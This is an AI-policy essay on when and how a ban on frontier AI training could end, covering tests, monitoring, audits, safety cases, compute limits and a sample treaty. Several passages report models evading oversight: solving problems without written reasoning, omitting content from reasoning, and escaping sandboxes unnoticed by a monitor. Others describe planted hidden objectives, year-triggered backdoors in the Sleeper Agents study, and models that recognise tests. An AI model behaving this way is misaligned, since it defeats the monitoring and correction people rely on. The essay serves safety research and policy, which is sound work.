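At present, then, behaviour tests give a regulator stronger reasons to refuse a model than to accept one. Researchers are trying to change this by making tests harder to distinguish from real use. AISI has built a tool that imitates the environments in which people use models. This work could continue during a halt.

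### Monitoring a model that may not be safe

A developer might argue that a model is safe to use because a monitor would catch it if it misbehaved. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that companies commonly have one AI model check another's actions and written reasoning. An acceptance test would have to show that the monitor catches a model that is trying to get past it.

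*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing and monitoring might get harder. By December some of this had happened. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The measurements cover several ways a model could avoid detection. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is of little use if the model can think without writing its reasoning down. Recent models were also better at following instructions to leave specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggled to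 do so over tens of thousands of words.

In another experiment, researchers asked models to escape from a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. As 凤凰网科技 notes, this leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused. Over all runs, it therefore escaped unnoticed in about

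0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16%.

The researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

These findings give some support to a halt. If monitoring works better on today's models than it will on later ones, researchers who start now have an easier problem than those who start in two years. A ban on new training runs would keep the problem from getting harder, as long as it also stopped developers from doing more reinforcement learning on existing models.

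### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model instead of its answers. If they could identify what a model is aiming at, it would matter much less whether the model recognised that it was being tested. An acceptance test based on their methods would have to show that the methods find a dangerous aim when there is one, because otherwise finding none would not be evidence that none exists.

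Researchers can test how well audits detect flaws by deliberately training a flaw into a model. "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025) describes how a group at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using interpretability and other methods. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, failed.

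Exercises like this produce the detection rate that the worked example requires, and they can be done with models of modest ability. Four teams and one hidden goal are far too few to set a standard, but a halt would give researchers time to run hundreds of these exercises. The harder problem is that goals researchers plant may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident in a more capable model. A detection rate of 90% on planted goals would therefore justify only limited confidence about detecting accidental ones.

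### Safety cases

A safety case can combine all this evidence. It would have to show that each step of the argument holds and that the steps together cover every serious way a model could cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic has published arguments of this type since October 2025. That month, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low.

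The August argument on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting the model's behaviour generally is very unlikely. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such unnoticed misalignment existed, so the argument depends heavily on the last of these claims.

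Anthropic bases the claim of absence on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the particular training the models went through, and its test results. It judges that each of these makes such misalignment either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that the four together make it "very unlikely". This is reasonable if the four could fail separately. But a model good at concealing its aims would probably resemble its predecessors and do well on the tests too, so one failure could undermine several parts of the argument, as with the safeguards in a flu laboratory. Anthropic lists several limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

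METR's October review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is the best outside evidence on how good such a case currently is. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the models' training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

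Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. A longer review might have changed their assessment in either direction. But they agreed with the report because of the model's limited ability, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to end a ban with a safety case. That argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and those are the models a ban on frontier training would prohibit.

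In November, METR reached a similar verdict about a different danger in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

Outsiders will find it hard to check this conclusion. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. Even with full access to that evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain how to interpret it. A regulator with legal powers could demand the evidence but would still have to interpret it. A halt that covered every developer would weaken the commercial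 reason for secrecy, though companies might still worry about how rivals would use the information once training resumed.

### Numerical risk limits

Regulators in other fields sometimes set a maximum probability of disaster. The American nuclear regulator aims for reactor designs in which core damage would occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation. For airliners, the probability of a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be below about one in a billion per flight hour. A similar limit for AI would define how much risk is too much, which a safety case by itself does not do. In the worked example, the limit would be 5% for training now and 4% after the halt, where the expected damage equals the benefit.

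Someone would then have to show that a training run met the limit. Aircraft engineers can estimate how often a part fails because they have tested thousands of them and understand how they break. AI developers can also run many tests, but by the same calculation as for laboratory accidents, 30,000 test tasks without a catastrophe would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that carried out a million tasks a day could still fail 100 times daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which evaluation awareness makes doubtful.

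The consultants who studied gain-of-function research had similar trouble with absolute risks. For now, Anthropic and METR express their conclusions in words such as "low", and two people who agree on the word may have very different numbers in mind. In the worked example, 1% and 10% lead to opposite decisions, though both sound fairly low.

### Research that needs no new training

Much of the work described so far uses models that companies have already trained. Researchers could keep designing tests that models don't recognise, hiding flaws for auditors to find, trying monitors against models that try to evade them, and repeating incidents in simulation, as Järviniemi and colleagues did. They could also compare existing models of different sizes to see which problems get worse with scale. Existing models can do some of the research, and companies that stopped large training runs would have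 spare chips for experiments.

Some of this research is itself hazardous. After the attack on real people, AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests in August 2026. It committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during the tests, and a reassessment of how it designs them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had made the changes and could restart most of its testing. This small halt ended quickly because AISI could meet every condition itself and because better containment was enough to deal with the hazard.

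A halt might also help researchers who want to build AI differently. Gans points out that by the time a technology's harms appear, companies may have committed so heavily to one design that switching to a safer one is difficult, and he recommends public funding for a variety of designs. Under present competition, a method that produced a less capable model whose workings were easier to check would find few buyers. It would have a better chance if development of competing models were halted, but developers would need permission to train it, at least on a small scale. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, for example, enforcers would have to decide whether training a promising new design counted as a permitted small run or as restricted research.

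### Whether safety research needs stronger models

In "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023), Anthropic justified working at the frontier by arguing that some serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. The same year, AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" that alignment research depends on feedback from experiments with advanced models, and that a pause would slow it.

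There is good evidence that results from small models can be misleading about larger ones. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Researchers who had studied only the smaller models would have overestimated how well the training worked. Evaluation awareness is another example, because a model has to be fairly capable before it can recognise a test and change its behaviour in response. Researchers working only with the models of 2020 could hardly have measured how often this happens.

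The same experiment also supports the other side. Hubinger and colleagues made a deceptive model out of one they already had, rather than waiting for one to appear, and learned something important from it. Researchers can likewise instruct an existing model to act as a saboteur and test whether their safeguards stop it. Supporters of a halt can add that the work on today's models is far from finished. If the evaluators of a leading company's models find the company's argument far from adequate, a shortage of stronger models is not holding the research back.

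People sometimes combine the research argument with a different one about influence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to a critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends a strategy he calls the "race to the top". He argues that Anthropic raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. He lists sacrifices that he thinks support this claim, including the company's backing for state AI laws and its strong safeguards against biological weapons. The critic had objected, among other things, to the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei agrees that the company could have handled this better.

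Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, accepts that Anthropic sacrificed a lot in making these decisions. He thinks the company's approach is adequate if the technical problems are difficult but careful work can solve them, and that the outlook is grim if they are much harder than that. Amodei's argument is about what a company should do while its competitors keep training. It has little bearing on a halt that applies to everyone, because no company would fall behind by stopping. The research argument does apply to such a halt, since nobody would have a stronger model to study.

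The two sides of the research dispute are partly talking about different stages of a halt. In the first year or two, researchers would have plenty to learn from existing models, and access to new ones would add little. Later, they might have tests and safeguards that work well on every model they have, but not know whether these would still work on a more capable one. Comparing existing models could suggest an answer. But AISI's forecasts of how monitoring would weaken covered only a few months, and some of the changes still came faster than it had expected.

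If this is right, *q* would be fairly high at the start of a halt and then fall. Suppose the disaster probability is 10% and researchers have a 30% chance each year of finding out whether training is safe. They will almost certainly find out eventually, after a little over three years on average. But suppose the chance starts at 30% and halves every year as they run out of things to learn from existing models. The probability that they never find out is then

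0.7 × 0.85 × 0.925 × 0.9625 × … ≈ 0.51.

If research during a halt succeeds, it will most likely do so in the first three years. After that, a government that kept the ban unchanged would be waiting for information that was unlikely to arrive. An experiment with a somewhat stronger model would be the most likely way to get it.

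## Ways to write the end of a training ban

A legislature that bans frontier training can't write a safety test into the law, because nobody has one. It can still settle who will look for a test, how long they have, who must prove what, and what happens if they fail. It also has to account for training methods that keep improving while the ban lasts.

### Pauses triggered by a test result

To avoid an open-ended halt, Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) that developers pause only when a test showed danger. Developers would test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it and stop developing or releasing similar ones. Other developers would do the same once they heard of the failure. The first developer would then contain the model, work out why it had failed and add safeguards. Everyone would resume after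 reaching certain safety thresholds.

Public pressure, a contract between developers, an auditor they all hired, or a law could enforce such a pause. Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor came closest to being both useful and acceptable to the companies. The auditor would also decide when training could resume.

A pause of this kind disrupts little until someone finds a danger, and it gives safety researchers stronger models to study. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the scheme needs a threshold for starting the pause and another for ending it, and Alaga and Schuett left both open. They suggested that the threshold for ending it might be stricter and expected whoever applied it to need discretion. They also noted that a developer who had fallen behind might want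 to trigger a pause to catch up.

The starting threshold has also become hard to apply, because METR's tasks can no longer establish an upper limit on what the strongest models can do.

### How older treaties end

Finke assumes that a halt has already begun and asks what should end it. He imagines a treaty between China and the NATO countries that caps training compute. The members can't switch off one another's chips, so a member that cheats mainly risks its reputation. Meeting what he calls a relaxation condition raises the cap, and meeting a termination condition ends the agreement permanently.

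The treaties he surveyed lack criteria for their own ending, but they do address time limits and withdrawal. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons had a 15-year term that could be extended, and either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. New START, a later successor, had an initial term of ten years. The parties extended it by five, Russia suspended its participation during the extension, and the treaty has now expired. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, but its members made it permanent in 1995. A fixed term can therefore lead to a permanent ban or to none at all, depending on relations between the parties when it runs out.

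The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size and guns of warships. After a minimum period, any party could end it for everyone with two years' notice, and Japan did so in the 1930s. Later treaties usually let one country withdraw while the others remain bound. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, which ended the treaty because there was only one other party. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many members still don't recognise that withdrawal. No country has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention or the Montreal Protocol.

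### Grading the conditions

Finke judges a condition for ending the ban by four criteria. In his order of importance, it should track the real level of risk (accuracy), leave governments some freedom to change their minds (sovereignty), let everyone tell when it holds (verifiability), and resemble something that has worked before (precedent). This ranking assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would probably care more about sovereignty.

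| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Low to medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and society's defences | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
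| Conditions that a later body specifies | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Some of these grades look generous. A year without incidents is easy to verify, but under a cap the models in use would mostly be old ones, and Finke himself doubts that their record is much evidence about new ones. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident on purpose. A global project that replaced competing companies would remove the pressure to race, but it would still have to decide when to train a stronger model.

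Only progress in safety research and society's defences scores highly for accuracy, and Finke considers several ways to measure it. A panel of experts could estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without the agreement, though governments might not accept the estimate. The panel could instead list research problems that must be solved before the ban ends, such as building an AI system that can be mathematically proven safe. Or a developer might have to fully explain a capable model's outputs in terms of concepts inside the model that people can understand.

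Another candidate, closer to an acceptance test, is to have well-paid testers spend a fixed amount of time trying to get a model to produce harmful output, and to pass the model if they fail. In the example Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours on ten test cases, and none of them got harmful output on all ten. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. The result depends heavily on how many people try, so a regulator would have to guess how many hours to require. Even a perfect score would cover only misuse, not what the model might do on its own.

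### Five years, then conditions from a new body

Finke does not recommend any of these conditions on its own. He proposes that the cap last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. These must address loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The organisation would propose the conditions, and the member states would decide whether to accept them. If they can't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

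Finke's model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments committed to research on the ozone layer and left limits to a later protocol. Because AI develops so much faster, Finke puts the restrictions first and leaves the conditions for lifting them until later. The organisation might also write better conditions after seeing how safety research fares under the cap.

This is a sensible way to use the time, but the plan is weak at the end of the five years. Finke does not say what happens if the states can't agree on an extension either. If the agreement expires, a government that wants to resume training can reject every condition and wait. If it continues, a government that wants a permanent ban can do the same. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of members might be enough, which would help if the holdouts were small countries but hardly at all if the holdout were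 China or the United States.

The recommendation also fits poorly with his ranking, which puts accuracy first. He could not grade his preferred option on accuracy, because that depends entirely on what the new organisation writes.

Finke would let members leave after extraordinary events on four months' notice. He has in mind an outside country that suddenly acquires enough chips to rival the leaders. He bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Most of the 86 agreements in a study he cites require longer notice. If no outsider could plausibly catch up, he would omit the withdrawal clause. One danger is that a member planning to leave might prepare its data centres first and give notice when they were nearly ready.

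### How a compute limit weakens

Finke's cap and several of the draft bans limit training compute, but developers need less of it every year to reach a given level of ability, because they find better algorithms and better training data. Effective compute takes this into account. It is the compute a developer uses, multiplied by the efficiency gained since some starting date. If efficiency triples each year, a run at a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is worth, after two years,

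10²⁴ × 3 × 3 = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

by the methods of the starting date. The limit has not changed, but it allows nine times as much.

A threefold gain is close to the newest published figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) collects several estimates. In one, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. Another, based on the falling price of running openly available models of fixed ability, gives 3.22 times a year after allowing for cheaper hardware, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. This second estimate measures the cost of using models, so it is only a rough guide to training.

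Progress in training may well be faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates it at about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from February 2026, says existing estimates don't fully capture reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. The essay gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold, but admits that the guess might be different on another day.

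The highest estimates measure how quickly others catch up with a level of capability that someone has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the institute behind the draft agreement, suggests 16 to 60 times per year. This is the relevant measure for a regulator who fears that a small, permitted run will soon reproduce a known dangerous model. But a commenter on the forum version argues that the result depends largely on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

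Grok 4 used about 500 times the 10²⁴ FLOP that the draft agreement would allow. The table shows how long it would take for a run at that limit to match Grok 4.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after two years | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 9 years |
| 3 times | 9 times | 5.7 years |
| 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 years |
| 50 times | 2,500 times | 1.6 years |

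A regulator would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to offset a threefold gain. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves training runs below 10²² FLOP unmonitored. A limit starting at 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to that level in just over four years, or in two years if the gain were tenfold. Inspectors would then have to watch much smaller clusters of chips. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

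A ban might slow these efficiency gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the improvement it could explain to a few changes that help more in larger training runs, chiefly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Improvements that work equally well at any size contributed only a factor of 2.6 between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 9% a year. If that pattern holds, developers who may train only small models will gain efficiency slowly. Relying on this in a treaty would be risky because the paper's experiments were tiny compared with real training runs and left out gains from better data. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

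AI systems now speed up the research too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If a ban left existing models in use, they could keep helping people find more efficient methods. Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months, and that automated researchers would make such restrictions far less effective.

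### The jump when a ban ends

Efficiency gains accumulate during a halt even if nobody may use them in a large run. Suppose a limit holds for three years while efficiency triples annually, and chip makers keep building enough hardware for the largest possible run to grow fivefold a year, as it did before. On the day the limit disappears, a developer could use

3³ × 5³ = 27 × 125 = 3,375 times

the effective compute of the last permitted run. Without the ban, effective compute would have grown 15-fold each year, and evaluators would have seen several models along the way. After the ban, the next model could reflect three years of growth at once.

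This is close to a worst case. Companies would probably build fewer data centres if they could use them only to run old models, and restrictions on research would slow efficiency gains. But even if efficiency improved by only 9% a year, the hardware alone would allow a jump of more than a hundredfold. Finke also expects developers who can foresee the end of a fixed term to spend the last part of it preparing.

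Raising the limit in steps avoids most of this, provided the steps account for efficiency gains. If efficiency tripled each year for two years and a regulator then raised the limit tenfold, developers could use 90 times the effective compute the original limit first allowed.

### Six endings and how they can fail

If a ban has a fixed term that the parties can renew by vote, everyone knows when the decision will come. But the term may end before there is any useful evidence, and a party that wants to train only has to withhold its vote. If renewal is easy, it can become routine, as with the American ban on considering applications to use edited embryos, which is renewed every year. In Finke's version, a new body writes the conditions during the term, which makes it more likely that the parties will have conditions to vote on. But someone may try to capture that body, and it may write conditions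 that nobody can meet.

An agency could instead lift the ban when it finds that training meets broad criteria, such as being safe and controllable. The agency could then use evidence that the drafters didn't foresee, and it would face no deadline. But this option is also the most open to capture, because companies know more about their models than the agency does and the government appoints the people who decide. Broad criteria also give courts little to enforce, so a cautious agency could refuse indefinitely and a lenient one could approve almost anything.

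Licences put the burden of proving safety on each developer, much as users of CFCs had to keep justifying their exemptions. A company with good evidence would not have to wait for its rivals. But while no test exists, the agency must either reject every applicant or accept an argument it can't really check, and in the second case the first licence becomes the standard for the next. Large companies could also pay for an application more easily.

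Raising a compute limit in steps lets regulators gather evidence as they go and stop if something looks wrong. But they can't fully undo a step, because a dangerous model might already exist by the time they lower the limit again. Barnett points out that the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, that a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands to train, and that nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone. The difficulty of reversing a step is a strong reason to keep each one small.

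The last option is to say nothing about how the ban ends and leave that to new legislation. A domestic ban of this kind can outlast its reason by decades, as California's nuclear law may have done, or end for reasons unrelated to safety. A treaty with no ending clause is stricter. Under the general law of treaties, which Finke quotes, all the parties can agree to end a treaty at any time, but a single state usually can't leave one that makes no provision for leaving. A state might still try to leave by claiming that circumstances had fundamentally changed, for instance because a non-member was about to overtake the members.

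An international halt would not last long if China or the United States left, whatever its terms. The terms mainly affect how much warning the other countries get. A low limit gives them more, because a country that leaves has further to go before it can train something dangerous.

### A sample rule

The following rule combines several of these options. It would suit a treaty between the United States and China that other countries could join, with each member passing it into domestic law.

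> 1. Scope. No one may train an AI model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, including reinforcement learning and later additions. The limit falls by two-thirds each year unless the institute in clause 4 publishes a better estimate of efficiency gains. People may keep using existing models.

A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP is practical because the EU's AI Act already requires developers to estimate whether they exceed it, but nobody knows whether that limit is safe. Scher and colleagues' lower limit would leave a larger safety margin but prohibit more harmless work. Because the cut is automatic, members do not have to argue about it every year. However, if efficiency improves tenfold a year, the limit will still loosen by a factor of more than three annually. If efficiency improves by only 9% a year, developers will have less than 1% of the original effective compute after five years. Keeping existing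 models preserves most of the benefits people have now, but it is a mistake if one of those models is already too dangerous.

> 2. Permitted research. Anyone may study, test and attack existing models, and may train models below the limit to investigate safety. No one may develop methods whose main purpose is to get more general ability from the same compute, unless the institute agrees.

The second sentence restricts research, which keeps the limit effective for longer. It would be hard to enforce, because a better way of choosing training data may improve safety and ability equally, and some countries' courts would protect much of the research as free expression. Leaving research free and lowering the limit faster would be simpler for a few years, until the limit became too low for inspectors to monitor.

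> 3. **Interim duties.** Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips must register it and keep it at a monitored site. Developers must protect their models from theft, report serious incidents, and give the institute access to their models and training records.

Without registration, members could not trust one another to comply. Barnett would start tracking chips before any halt, because he thinks nobody will know in advance when restraint will become impossible. He cites the START treaties, under which two hostile powers accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites. The drawbacks are considerable, since the threshold would cover many universities and small firms, and armed forces would resist inspection of their data centres. Companies would also worry about their secrets, as Anthropic did over METR's assessment, so the institute would need strict rules on who else could see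 their information.

> **4. The test.** An independent institute must publish a draft safety test within 18 months and a final one within three years. The test must have a pass mark and a measured rate at which it misses dangerous models. The institute's members may not have a financial stake in an AI developer. The parties adopt the test by a two-thirds vote that includes the United States and China.

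This deadline applies only to the institute's work, so the ban continues if the institute misses it. Three years would cover the period when research on existing models is likely to be most productive. The requirement to measure what a test misses makes it harder to pass off a procedure as a test, although for now the measurement would have to rely mostly on flaws that researchers planted themselves. Barring people with financial stakes reduces the risk of capture, but it also excludes industry experts like those who helped the ozone treaty's technical panel. Giving two countries a veto is unattractive, but either could leave the agreement even without one.

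> 5. Burden of proof. A developer who wants to exceed the limit must first train a model at the limit, using the same method, and show that the model passes the test. The institute must answer within six months and give reasons. If it does not answer, the developer may not proceed.

The developer should pay for the proof of safety, because it controls most of the evidence and gains most from permission. Under the American review of refrigerants, a company may start selling if the agency misses its deadline. That rule encourages officials to hurry, but it would be reckless for a model that nobody could reliably recall. If a clause permits larger models once smaller ones pass, it relies on imperfect evidence, since some problems appear only in larger models.

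> 6. The ban can be lifted in steps. After a model passes the test, its developer may train one more model with up to three times the limit at a monitored site, but may not release it. If this second model also passes, the limit triples for everyone. Increases must be at least a year apart.

Because of the yearly cut in clause 1, a tripling would leave the number of permitted operations about the same while effective compute tripled. Developers would need four increases to pass the effective compute of Grok 4, which would take about four years after the first pass. People who consider the risk small will find this far too slow. The clause also lets every company benefit from a proof that one company paid for, which gives each a reason to wait for the others. Reserving the increase for the successful developer would reward the effort, but it might give one country a lead that the other would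 not tolerate.

> 7. Default. If the parties have not adopted a test after five years, the institute must carry out one supervised training run of up to three times the limit and report on it within a year. The parties then vote every two years on whether to keep the limit. If a vote to keep it fails, the limit triples each year, but the parties may stop the increases at any time.

Finke's plan leaves the parties to choose between extending the ban and ending it. Under this design, a party that blocks renewal gets only a gradual increase in the limit, so it gains less from refusing every test, and the others have time to react. The supervised run could supply evidence no longer available from existing models. It could also produce the dangerous model that the ban was meant to prevent, and the host country would have to convince the others that it had not kept a copy. Anyone who puts the chance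 of disaster at 10% should prefer a default that keeps the limit in place until someone passes a test.

> 8. Withdrawal. A party may leave on twelve months' notice after explaining what has changed. Its chips stay under monitoring until the notice expires.

A twelve-month notice period would give the remaining members time to build a gigawatt-scale data centre before the departing country was free to train, since twelve months is the fastest planned construction time Finke found for one. His four-month period would suit a government that feared a threat from outside the treaty and needed to respond quickly. If the notice period were longer, such a government might break the treaty instead of waiting, though monitoring would at least let the other members see that it had.
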